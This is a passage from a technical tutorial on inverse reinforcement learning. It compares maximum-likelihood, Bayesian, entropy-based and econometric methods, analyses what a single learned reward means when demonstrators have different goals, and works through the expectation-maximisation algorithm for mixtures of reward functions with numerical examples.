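Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions representing the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the demonstrated actions and rescales the result to get a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, the peak of the posterior is the maximum-likelihood reward.

MLIRL had no finite answer for the walker who went around a puddle once. If every gap between the two action values from −10 to 10 was equally plausible before the walk, then with β = 0.5 the posterior mean gap is about 4.4. There is still a 14% chance that the walker prefers going through the puddle, a measure of doubt that MLIRL doesn't give. The mean depends heavily on the prior, though. Widening the range to −20 to 20 raises the mean to 9.7.

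Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so they estimate it with a random walk through reward functions. Each new reward requires an updated policy. According to Vroman, a few steps of policy improvement are usually enough because neighbouring rewards have similar optimal policies, but the method still takes a lot of computation.

### One reward for all the data

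All of these methods, as originally stated, assume a single reward function. Feature matching starts by averaging the feature totals of all the demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL and its causal version, like MLIRL, multiply the probabilities of all the demonstrations under the same θ.

Bayesian IRL might seem to be an exception because it returns many rewards. But its posterior is

P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(demonstration 1 | θ) × P(demonstration 2 | θ) × …,

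with the same θ in every factor. The distribution expresses doubt about which single reward produced all the data, and more data normally narrows it. Letting the demonstrations have different rewards requires a different model, such as the later extension of Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process.

The assumption of a single reward function still allows trips to have different destinations, as the taxi study shows. The model was given each trip's destination and treated it as the place where the trip's costs ended. Ziebart and colleagues could also guess a hidden destination from the first part of a trip, choosing among five candidates. The weights on speed, turns and types of road stayed the same for every trip and all 25 drivers, and the paper calls them the drivers' "collective utility function".

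### Seven algorithms on a grid

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compared seven algorithms on data from a single demonstrator in a 16 × 16 grid. The grid was divided into 16 square regions, each with its own feature and a random reward weight. The agent could move in four directions, but each move had a 30% chance of going somewhere random. The demonstrations followed the optimal policy for the true reward and were cut off at 60 steps. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with up to about 150 demonstrations.

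Besides MLIRL, maximum entropy IRL and projection, the comparison included four other algorithms:

- Policy matching adjusts a reward until its Boltzmann policy is as close as possible to the demonstrator's estimated policy.
- MWAL treats learning as a game against an opponent who picks the reward weights that make the learner look worst relative to the demonstrator.
- LPAL solves a related problem by linear programming.
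- LPIRL, which was new, rearranges LPAL's linear program so that it also returns reward weights.

With 30 or more demonstrations, MLIRL's policy earned the most true reward. LPAL and LPIRL also did well, but maximum entropy IRL did worse. Thirty demonstrations contain at most 1,800 actions, or about seven per square.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest that maximum entropy IRL is best suited to very long demonstrations. This is plausible because maximum entropy IRL matches feature totals over whole paths, and the totals can't be compared directly if it plans over more steps than the demonstrations contain. MLIRL scores each action separately, so a shorter demonstration only gives it fewer actions to score. Maximum entropy IRL did better in a later driving test with longer demonstrations, but that test also used a different task and different features.

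The 30% chance of a random move could also explain the result, since the 2008 method assumes that randomness has little effect. Vroman later repeated the comparison with the causal version, which doesn't need that assumption. MLIRL and policy matching did best. The causal version put its highest weight on the region with the second-highest true reward and gave the demonstrations a log-likelihood of around −200. However, it ran for only 100 iterations, compared with 1,000 for the other algorithms, so it may not have finished. Neither experiment shows why the entropy methods did worse.

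The test also suited MLIRL in other ways. The researchers turned learned rewards into behaviour with a Boltzmann policy, which MLIRL also assumes when it fits them. Another algorithm could rank the regions correctly but return small weights, which would make its Boltzmann policy close to random. The true reward was also exactly linear in the learners' features. The result is good evidence that MLIRL can learn from a few dozen short demonstrations when its assumptions about the reward hold, but five repetitions on one kind of grid can't establish a general ranking of the algorithms.

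### Rust's estimator

Economists had a very similar method much earlier. In 1987, Rust studied when a maintenance manager chooses to replace a bus engine. The state is the engine's mileage, and the unknown parameters describe the costs of maintenance and replacement. Like MLIRL, Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm solves the planning problem for each guess at the parameters, then uses the likelihood of the recorded decisions to improve the guess.

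For given action values, the likelihood of the decisions is the same as MLIRL's with β = 1: a sum of log π(a|s), with the same exponential formula for π. The difference is in how the two methods value the future:

MLIRL: V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

Rust: V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

For action values of 2 and 0, the first formula gives 1.76 and the second gives 2.13. The gap of 0.37 is the entropy of the choice.

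The gap arises because randomness means different things in the two models. In Rust's model, factors that the researcher can't see add a random amount to the value of each option. These amounts average zero, but the manager tends to pick an option when its amount is high. Kang shows that an option chosen with probability π brings an average extra value of −log π when it is chosen. Someone who chooses evenly between two equally good roads therefore gains 0.69 on average by taking whichever suits them better that day. In MLIRL, the same choice is made at random and adds no value.

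This also explains the example of the three routes from A to B. Rust's formula adds log 2 = 0.69 to the value of the junction where two routes split. Without discounting, this makes the road to that junction twice as likely as the other road, so each route gets a third of the trips, as in maximum entropy IRL. If real drivers took the two roads out of A equally often, MLIRL would assign all three routes the same reward, while Rust's estimator would assign a higher reward to the route that avoids the junction.

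*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that maximum causal entropy IRL, Rust's algorithm and two later econometric methods belong to one class of optimisation problems. Their main computational differences come from how each approximates future value.

### Reading the values off the choices

In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid repeated planning. They start by estimating how often the person chooses each action in each state. Under the exponential formula with β = 1, the difference between two action values is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the driver who stayed behind a slower car three times out of four, this gives the gap as log 3, or about 1.10, without any search. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017) brought this idea into IRL to avoid value iteration.

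Differences alone don't determine the rewards. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, use a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar to fill the gap. Suppose the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action and written a₀ here. In Rust's model, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γ Σ T(s,a₀,s′)V(s′) − log π(a₀|s).

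This gives one linear equation for each state, and solving them together gives all the values. The other rewards follow from

r(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′)V(s′).

The solution is unique only because the analyst supplied the anchor rewards. Different anchors would produce different rewards but exactly the same behaviour, so the analyst can't tell from the data if the anchors were wrong.

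*Deep Inverse Q-Learning with Constraints* (Kalweit et al., 2020) uses the same log-probability differences in a closed-form method called inverse action-value iteration. The method solves a small set of linear equations for the rewards in each state, using the ordinary maximum over action values as the value of the future. It needs no features and no search over reward weights, so some models of demonstrations with changing rewards use it to refit each reward. But it needs a good estimate of every choice probability. If an action never appears in the data, its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so the analyst has to smooth the estimates first.

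### Removing MLIRL's other requirements

MLIRL requires the reward to be linear in known features and the transition probabilities to be known, and it has to plan again for every gradient step. Later methods remove one or more of these requirements.

Vroman replaces the linear reward with any function that a standard regression program can fit. The algorithm computes how the likelihood changes with the reward of each state, adjusts those rewards slightly, and fits a regression from the features to the adjusted rewards. The fitted function supplies the rewards for the next round. In one test, only states that were both red and striped had a reward. The goal was three steps away, and states with just one of the two features were closer, so no linear reward could make the demonstrator's first move the best one. MLIRL always chose the wrong direction and did worse than random choice. The same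 likelihood method with a regression tree learned the right behaviour from a few demonstrations.

*Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) removes the need for known transition probabilities by using Q-learning, which updates action values from individual observed steps. One of the method's two versions, Q-averaging, values the next state at the plain average of its action values, as if the demonstrator chose the next action completely at random. On a 5 × 5 grid with no random moves, Q-averaging reached an average log-likelihood of −29.3, compared with −36.5 for MLIRL.

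But Q-averaging learned worse rewards. The demonstrator was avoiding blue squares, which MLIRL gave a weight of −49 and Q-averaging gave about 0. When moves had a 10% chance of slipping sideways, MLIRL gave blue squares −72 and Q-averaging gave them +151. Jain and colleagues explain that some demonstrations then entered blue squares by accident, and a learner without the transition probabilities couldn't tell an accident from a choice. If two methods model the demonstrator differently, the one with the higher likelihood hasn't necessarily found the better reward.

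Jain and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of real cars on a Californian freeway to learn how drivers respond when another car merges ahead of them. Q-averaging again had the highest likelihood, partly because MLIRL had to rely on a rough estimate of the transition probabilities. The 260 recordings covered many driving styles, but the researchers note that their method is limited to a single expert. They therefore had to pick one style by hand before fitting a reward, and kept only 12 recordings in which the driver accelerated often.

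The single-loop method of Zeng and colleagues removes the full round of planning and also allows neural-network rewards. Given one demonstration of a simulated four-legged robot, it learned a policy that scored 4,984, against 5,926 for the demonstrator and 760 for a program that copied the demonstrated actions. In another test, the researchers learned a reward from an intact robot and used it to train a disabled one. The disabled robot scored 188, against 320 when it trained on the true reward and 156 with the best competing method.

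For neural-network rewards, Zeng and colleagues guarantee only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a reward that isn't the best. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to global optimality, but requires a sufficiently wide network. The 2022 method must also run its policy in the environment or a simulator during training. A later offline version uses only recorded data but must estimate the transition probabilities, and Kang and colleagues point out that the data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

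The method of Kang and colleagues works offline without estimating transition probabilities, assuming a linear reward or running an inner planning loop. It fits the action values directly by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions. On its own, this term would only teach the learner to copy the demonstrator, because any action values with the right differences between them would fit the recorded actions equally well. The second is the squared Bellman error for the anchor actions, which measures how far each anchor action's value is from its known reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

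Recorded data makes the second term hard to estimate. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting and any immediate reward, the correct action value is 5, but each recorded outcome differs from it by 5, so the squared error comes out as 25 when it should be zero. The algorithm corrects for this by training a second function alongside the action values. Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the true action values, with a statistical error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded steps. In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including versions with very large state spaces, it matched or outperformed existing methods.

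The method can recover rewards only in states that the demonstrator reaches, and it still needs the anchor rewards. The proof also assumes that every recorded decision came from the same optimal policy, so it doesn't cover a bus company whose records combine the decisions of two managers who disagree about what a breakdown costs.

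## What does it learn when the demonstrators wanted different things?

MLIRL returns a set of weights whether or not a single reward function produced the demonstrations. Given the pooled records of two bus managers who disagree about the cost of a breakdown, it returns one cost. This estimate depends partly on chance when there are few records, but as records accumulate it converges to a value predictable from statistical theory.

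### The closest available model

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum-likelihood estimates still converge to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. The limit is the version of the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(g‖f) = Σ g(x) log[g(x)/f(x)],

where g(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and f(x) is the model's probability. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

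Stanford lecture notes give a short derivation. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood approaches the expected value of log f(x) under the true distribution g, which equals the expected value of log g(x) minus the divergence D(g‖f). Only the divergence depends on the model's parameters, so the parameters that maximize this limit also minimize the divergence. The steps of a demonstration depend on each other, but White's later book extends the theory to dependent data, as Shalizi explains in a review.

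MLIRL adds up log π(a|s) over the recorded steps, so the demonstrations affect the answer only through how often each action occurs in each state. An analyst could cut all the demonstrations into single steps, shuffle them and still get the same weights. Let d(s) be the share of recorded steps that start in state s, and let p(a|s) be the share of those steps in which the demonstrator took action a. With enough data, MLIRL minimises

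Σ d(s) D(p(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), with the sum over all states s.

It therefore looks for the Boltzmann policy closest to the pooled action frequencies, and errors in busy states count the most.

These frequencies weight each group by how often it visits the state. If group k supplies a share w_k of all the steps, spends a share d_k(s) of its own steps in state s and follows policy π_k, then

p(a|s) = Σ w_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) / Σ w_k d_k(s), with both sums over the groups.

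Suppose half the drivers are careful and pass a slower car 10% of the time, while the other half are hurried and pass 90% of the time. If the hurried drivers come up behind slower cars four times as often, they supply 80% of the records in that state. The pooled frequency of passing is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, although the two groups are the same size.

### One reward can match any set of averages

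If the reward can take any value for each state and action, a single reward function can reproduce the pooled frequencies exactly. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and set

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s),

where c(s) is any number that depends only on the state. Then exp(βQ(s,a)) equals π(a|s) times exp(βc(s)). The second factor is the same for every action in the state, so it cancels in the Boltzmann formula and leaves π.

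The remaining step is to find a reward that produces these action values. The Boltzmann average of the values in state s is V(s) = c(s) − H(s)/β, where H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the choice. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q(s,a) leaves the reward:

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′)[c(s′) − H(s′)/β].

In the simplest case, c(s) = H(s)/β. Every state then has a value of zero, and the reward equals the action value. Value iteration starting from zero finds these values in one sweep, so the doubts about convergence don't arise. Under this reward, the demonstrator never has to think ahead and prefers common actions to rare ones.

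Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the equivalent result for the maximum-entropy demonstrator. For any policy with positive probabilities and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a recent version, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory of which rewards fit a policy to cover much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. A close match to the demonstrators' action frequencies is therefore no evidence that they shared a reward function.

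A reward with only a few features may not match even the demonstrators' average behavior. A policy with 100 states and four actions has 300 free probabilities, so three feature weights can't fit every such policy. Neither can a reward that depends only on the state, which has at most 100 numbers. Suppose walkers meet two forks, each with a puddle on one side, and the only feature is stepping in a puddle. Walkers who stay dry 90% of the time pass only the first fork, and walkers who enjoy splashing and stay dry 10% of the time pass only the second. Any weight on puddles gives the same probability of staying dry at both forks, so if the forks get equal traffic, the fitted probability is 0.5 at each. In this case, an analyst who compares the fitted probabilities with the observed frequencies will see that something is wrong.

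### A repeated choice between left and right

When the averages do match, the fitted model is still wrong about how each demonstrator's choices are correlated. Suppose each demonstration consists of ten identical choices between left and right, and no choice affects later ones. Half the demonstrators go left with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. With β = 1, the value of left minus the value of right is ln 9, or about 2.2, for the first group and about −2.2 for the second.

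The pooled frequency of going left is 0.5, so the fitted gap is zero. MLIRL has learned a reward that values both options equally, which none of the demonstrators has. It doesn't recover either group's reward because that would fit the pooled data much worse. The average log-likelihood of a choice is −0.69 under the fitted reward but −1.20 under either group's own reward, because each group's reward gives a probability of only 0.1 to most of the other group's choices.

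The fitted reward predicts the first move as well as the true mixture does, but its predictions about whole demonstrations are far off.

| Event | Probability under the true mixture | Probability under the single reward |
|---|---|---|
| The first move is left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another left follows one left | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Another left follows two lefts | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| At least nine of ten moves go the same way | 0.74 | 0.02 |
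| Five moves go each way | 0.0015 | 0.25 |

The 0.82 comes from updating on the first move. A demonstrator who has gone left once belongs to the first group with probability 0.9, so the chance of another left is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. Under the single reward, the forecast stays at 0.5 however many lefts came before. A particular sequence of nine lefts and one right has a probability of 0.0194 under the mixture and 0.00098 under the single reward, so the mixture makes it about 20 times more likely.

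Now suppose that 75% of the demonstrators prefer left. The pooled frequency of left is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the fitted gap is 0.85. This is less than half the majority's real gap, and it doesn't show that a minority prefers right. A group in which everybody mildly preferred left would produce the same reward.

If a planner acts on this reward by always going left, the majority loses nothing. Each member of the minority loses 2.2 per choice, for an EVD of 22 over ten undiscounted choices. In the evenly split case, the learned reward favors neither direction, and a planner that tosses a coin gives everyone an EVD of 11.

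The learned reward differs from the average of the groups' rewards. Weighted 75 to 25, the two groups' reward gaps average 1.10, but the learned gap is 0.85 because the likelihood averages probabilities rather than rewards. Deliberately designing a compromise reward also has limits. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that one reward function can rank policies according to several others only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. For example, it can't rank policies by how well they serve whichever group does worst, unless the same group does worst under every policy.

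*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter version of the left-or-right problem. Its example is a grid in which the state is only the agent's position, with four policies: always up, always down, always left and always right. No reward function makes these four better than all other policies. Skalse and Abate explain that a policy which mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal. So if a reward makes "always left" and "always up" optimal, a policy that goes left in some squares and up in others is optimal too.

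Each of the four policies is easy to reward by itself, but a single reward can't express the rule that whoever starts out going left keeps going left. Abel and colleagues also found this problem in small random environments, mostly with four states and three actions. The more the policies in an acceptable set differed from each other, the less often a reward function could single out that set.

Adding the previous move to the state would remove this limit, because the reward could then be higher for repeating that move. In the evenly split example, a model with such a reward would correctly assign a probability of 0.82 to moving left again after a left move. But the reward would represent the demonstrators as liking repetition, when each of them prefers one direction.

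### When one reward is still right

A single reward function can be correct for people with different goals if the state includes the goal, as with the driver's meeting or the taxi drivers' destinations, and the features depend on it. A feature for moving towards the destination does, but a feature for moving left would still give everybody the same preference.

A single reward can also be right when demonstrators share a goal and differ only in skill. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how far real behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the learned reward goes wrong. They assume that the demonstrator has one true reward function, and that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward whose predicted policy matches it. They call the model robust to a particular departure if the learned reward is always equivalent to the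 true one. Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

For the Boltzmann model, the learned reward has the right optimal policies as long as the real policy gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest probability. The exact probabilities don't matter. A mixture of skilled and clumsy demonstrators meets this condition if each chooses the best action most often, because averaging their policies leaves that action the most likely.

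Averaging can still distort how strong the preferences look. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1 in one state and by 4 in another, and half the demonstrators have β = 0.5 while the others have β = 3. That action then has an average probability of 0.79 in the first state and 0.94 in the second. A fit with β = 1 infers gaps of 1.3 and 2.8, so the second preference looks only about twice as strong as the first instead of four times. The stronger kind of equivalence allows a wrong value of β but no other error in the Boltzmann model, and a mixture of several values generally doesn't match that model with any single β.

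There is a further catch with MLIRL. Skalse and Abate calculate action values on the assumption that all later choices will be optimal, so β has no effect on which action is best. In MLIRL, the action values allow for the demonstrator's own future mistakes. Suppose a short path runs beside a pit. A skilled walker takes it, while a clumsy one who might fall in goes the long way round. Their reward functions are the same but their most likely actions are different, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that MLIRL can safely pool them. (Telling such a pair from two walkers with different goals is a separate problem.)

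The theorem assumes one true reward, so it doesn't directly cover demonstrators with different goals, but its condition can be applied to one group at a time. If a group's best action is the most common one in every state of the pooled data, the learned reward will have that group's optimal policies. This condition holds for the 75% who prefer left but not for the 25% who prefer right. With more states, the most common action may be one group's best action in some states and the other group's in others, depending on how often each group visits each state. The optimal policy under the learned reward can then be one that neither group would choose.

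### Errors in the rest of the model

Even when the demonstrators share a goal, the model can be wrong about their behaviour, the transition probabilities or the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a fuller account of these errors.

A model that assumes a strictly optimal demonstrator isn't robust to any error. If the learned reward has to rank every policy correctly, the maximum causal entropy model allows only a wrong weight on randomness, just as the Boltzmann model allows a wrong β. None of the three models is robust to wrong transition probabilities. Nor are they robust to a wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This is a problem because, as Skalse and Abate note, analysts often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

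These results require the optimal policies to be exactly right, and the 2022 paper presumed that small errors in the transition probabilities or discount factor would do little harm. The 2024 theorems give more cause for concern about using a reward in a new environment. Even if the transition probabilities differ in only one state, some pairs of rewards that fit the original behaviour are as far apart as the paper's measure allows when compared in the new environment. This is the worst case over all reward functions. The 2022 paper notes that its negative results may not hold for a restricted set, so a short list of well-chosen features can help.

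Because of this sensitivity to discounting, it isn't safe to pool demonstrations from people who share a reward function but differ in patience. If the analyst treats them separately, however, their policies can together determine the reward up to a constant, much as observing one agent in two environments can. Cao and colleagues prove this for maximum-entropy demonstrators whose discount factors or transition probabilities differ in a suitable way.

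### Testing the single-reward assumption

When the demonstrations are labelled by person, the result of Cao and colleagues also provides a test of whether two people share a reward function. Their theorem allows for the case where no reward function is consistent with both people's policies. With 100 states and four actions, a shared reward has to satisfy 400 equations with only 200 unknowns, so if the two people have different rewards, the equations will usually have no solution. Observed action frequencies are noisy, so the analyst has to judge whether the mismatch is larger than chance would produce. The test is simpler if everybody faces the same environment with the same β and discount factor. A shared reward then implies a shared policy, so the analyst can compare how often each person takes each action in the same state.

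Without labels, the only evidence of separate groups is how choices correlate within a demonstration. If every demonstration contained just one choice between left and right, no amount of data could distinguish two opposed groups from one indifferent group, because both would go left half the time. With two choices per demonstration, the probability of going left twice is 0.25 under the single reward but 0.41 under the mixture, so enough data can distinguish them.

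#### Correlation between choices

One check is to take each step where an action is available and subtract its fitted probability from 1 if the demonstrator takes it, or from 0 if not. If the fitted policy is right, these differences average zero whatever happened earlier, so differences from separate steps of a demonstration are uncorrelated. In the evenly split example, the correlation between any two choices is 0.64. The number of lefts per demonstration therefore has a variance of 16.9, compared with the 2.5 that the single reward implies.

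White derived tests for a wrong model from the information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood is expected to curve around its peak. In a correct model, this curvature equals the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. If each demonstration counts as one observation, the test here compares the same two numbers, a curvature of 2.5 and a variance of 16.9. Because they differ, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of √(16.9/2.5), or 2.6, and an analyst who relied on it would be too confident that the demonstrators were indifferent.

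Demonstrators' habits can also cause correlation, as can something that lasts for a whole demonstration but is missing from the recordings, such as rain. Using too few features can produce it too, because a demonstration that stays in a badly fitted part of the environment will show the same error repeatedly. Before attributing the correlation to different goals, the analyst should check that the fitted probabilities match the average frequencies in each state.

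#### Likelihood on new demonstrations

Another check is to fit one model with a single reward function and another with two, then compare their likelihoods on held-out demonstrations. The two-reward model calculates a demonstration's probability under each reward and averages them, weighted by group size. In the evenly split example, the true mixture gives an average log-likelihood of −3.94 per demonstration, compared with −6.93 for the single reward.

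The analyst has to hold out complete demonstrations and score each one as a whole. If the analyst instead scores each step separately, without using the earlier steps, the mixture also gives every choice of left a probability of 0.5 and loses all of its advantage. Testing on held-out demonstrations protects against a second reward function that only fits noise, but a second function can still improve predictions by capturing the effect of a habit or a missing feature.

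#### A bootstrapped likelihood-ratio test

A likelihood-ratio test uses the same data for fitting and testing. Its statistic is twice the increase in maximum log-likelihood from adding the second reward function. This can't be negative, since the larger model includes the smaller one as a special case, so the analyst needs to know how large an increase chance alone would produce. The threshold usually comes from the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter.

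That threshold isn't valid here because it relies on the log-likelihood having a single smooth peak around the true parameters when the smaller model is right. A model with two reward functions reduces to one if the second group has a size of zero, which leaves that group's reward weights undetermined, or if the two reward functions are identical, which leaves the group sizes undetermined. In the first case, the group size is also at the edge of its allowed range. The likelihood then has flat ridges instead of a single peak, and the statistic doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution implied by the parameter count.

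A parametric bootstrap estimates the threshold by simulation:

1. Fit a single reward function to the real demonstrations.
2. Use its Boltzmann policy to simulate a new data set with the same number of demonstrations, starting states and lengths.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and compute the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and see how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

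If none of 99 simulated data sets has a statistic as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/100. For 20 demonstrations from the evenly split example, the real statistic would be around 120, far larger than data from a single reward would plausibly produce.

The 99 repetitions require 198 additional fits, each with its own planning, so the test takes a lot of computation. The analyst should give every fit the same number of random starts, since a poor local maximum in the simulated fits would make the real statistic look more unusual than it is. The simulated data are generated on the assumption that the features, transition probabilities and discount factor are correct, so an error in any of them can also lead to a rejection.

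## How can demonstrations be sorted by reward function while the rewards are learned?

Usually an analyst knows neither the reward functions nor which one produced each demonstration. The analyst could run MLIRL once per group if the demonstrations were already sorted, or work out which reward function probably produced each demonstration if the reward functions were known. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues estimate both together with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure that here estimates the missing labels from the current rewards, refits the rewards to those estimates, and repeats. EM-MLIRL is the version that uses MLIRL for the refitting.

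### The mixture likelihood

EM-MLIRL assumes K reward functions with weights θ₁ to θ_K, where the analyst chooses K in advance. For each demonstration, a hidden draw picks reward function k with probability ρₖ, and the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann policy πₖ for that reward throughout the demonstration. The method therefore still assumes a single reward function within each demonstration, but allows it to differ between demonstrations.

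Let P(ξ|θₖ) be the product of πₖ(a|s) over all the steps of demonstration ξ. Since the draw is hidden, the probability of the demonstration is an average over the reward functions, and the log-likelihood of the data is

L = Σᵢ log [Σₖ ρₖ P(ξᵢ|θₖ)],

where i runs over the N demonstrations and k over the reward functions. With one reward function, the logarithm turned a long product into a simple sum over steps. Here the sum over k stands in the way, so the best value of each θₖ depends on all the others.

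### The E-step

The E-step holds the rewards and shares fixed and applies Bayes' rule to each demonstration:

zᵢₖ = ρₖ P(ξᵢ|θₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(ξᵢ|θⱼ).

The result is the posterior weight, the probability that demonstration i came from reward function k. The transition probabilities would appear in every term of the numerator and denominator, so they cancel.

Half of the demonstrators go left with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. If the model already has the right rewards, the first reward gives a demonstration of two lefts a probability of 0.81 and the second gives it 0.01. The demonstration's posterior weight on the first reward is therefore 0.81/0.82 = 0.988. A left followed by a right has a probability of 0.09 under both rewards, so its weight is 0.5. Each left multiplies the odds on the first reward by nine and each right divides them by nine, so six lefts and four rights also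 give a weight of 0.988.

Each demonstration's likelihood should be multiplied by the share ρₖ only once. The formula in the 2011 paper puts ρₖ directly after πₖ(a|s), where a programmer could read it as part of the product over steps. For a ten-step demonstration and shares of 0.75 and 0.25, that mistake would turn prior odds of 3 to 1 into 59,049 to 1.

### The M-step

If the labels were known, the log-likelihood would be a sum of log ρₖ + log P(ξᵢ|θₖ) over the demonstrations, using the right k for each. The M-step averages this over the possible labels, using the posterior weights, and maximises the result:

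F = Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log ρₖ + Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log P(ξᵢ|θₖ).

The first double sum contains only the shares, and the second contains only the reward weights. Within the second, each θₖ appears only in the terms with index k. The M-step therefore splits into K + 1 independent problems.

The best value for each share is the average posterior weight, ρₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ / N, because KL divergence is never negative and so the first double sum is largest there. For each reward function, the remaining problem is to maximise Σᵢ zᵢₖ log P(ξᵢ|θₖ). This is the ordinary MLIRL log-likelihood with demonstration i's term multiplied by zᵢₖ, so MLIRL can solve it unchanged. A demonstration with a weight of 0.5 on each of two reward functions counts as half a demonstration for each.

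Babeş-Vroman and colleagues take the outline of this derivation from Bilmes's *A Gentle Tutorial of the EM Algorithm* (1998), which covers mixtures of bell curves, among other models. For those mixtures, the M-step only computes weighted means and variances, while in EM-MLIRL it has to solve K inverse reinforcement learning problems.

### A run from a bad starting guess

Suppose there are 100 demonstrations, each with two choices. Both choices are left in 41, both are right in 41, and 18 have one of each, which are the expected counts for the two groups. EM starts with a poor guess that left has probability 0.6 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second, and that each reward accounts for half of the demonstrations.

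The E-step gives the first reward a weight of 0.692 on each left-left demonstration, 0.5 on each mixed one and 0.308 on each right-right one. These weights add up to 50, so the first reward's share of the demonstrations stays at 0.5. Counted with these weights, the demonstrations contain 100 choices, of which 65.8 are left, so the M-step raises the first reward's probability of going left to 0.658. The second reward's probability of going left falls by the same amount. Further rounds increase the difference between the two probabilities.

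| Round | Probability of left under the first reward | Its weight on a left-left demonstration | Average log-likelihood per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.692 | −1.361 |
| 1 | 0.658 | 0.787 | −1.327 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.885 | −1.267 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.952 | −1.203 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.978 | −1.171 |
| 5 | 0.892 | 0.986 | −1.165 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.988 | −1.165 |

EM finds the true rewards here partly because the starting guess was symmetrical. With only two choices per demonstration, other mixtures fit the data exactly as well as the true one. For example, 60% of demonstrators could go left with probability 0.827 and the other 40% with probability 0.010. A third choice in each demonstration would rule out these alternatives.

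### When the likelihood can fall

The likelihood in the table rises every round, and with an exact M-step it can never fall. To see why, write the probability of a demonstration as P(ξ) = P(ξ,k) / P(k|ξ), which is true for every k. Taking logarithms, averaging over k with the posterior weights and adding up the demonstrations gives

L = F − Σᵢ Σₖ zᵢₖ log P(k|ξᵢ).

The weights zᵢₖ now stay fixed while the rewards and shares change. Before the change, P(k|ξᵢ) = zᵢₖ, which is where the second part, including its minus sign, is smallest. The change therefore cannot decrease the second part, so L rises by at least as much as F does.

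Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, prove this for EM in general. Their theorem also covers generalised EM, in which the M-step only has to avoid lowering F. This is useful because exact M-steps are slow. With K = 5 and ten rounds, EM runs MLIRL 50 times. Vroman reports 40 seconds for 1,000 gradient steps on a small grid, so 50 runs of that length would take more than half an hour. A few gradient steps per round keep the guarantee if they start from the current weights and are small enough to raise F.

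The published algorithm doesn't meet that condition. MLIRL starts from random weights each time it runs and stops after a preset number of steps, so it can return a worse reward than the previous round did. Even a long run can end at a lower local maximum. Vroman lists a guaranteed increase in likelihood among EM's advantages, but an implementation must either start from the old weights or keep them whenever the new ones give a lower F. An inner method that doesn't maximise likelihood removes the guarantee altogether.

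#### Local maxima

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still converge to the wrong estimate. *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* (Wu, 1983) shows that, under certain conditions, EM's limit points are stationary points, where the slope of the likelihood is zero. Its guarantee of convergence to the unique best estimate requires, among other conditions, that the likelihood have a single peak. The likelihood of a mixture of different rewards always has several peaks, if only because swapping the names of two reward functions leaves it unchanged. These duplicate peaks are harmless because they describe the same mixture, but other stationary points can give worse estimates.

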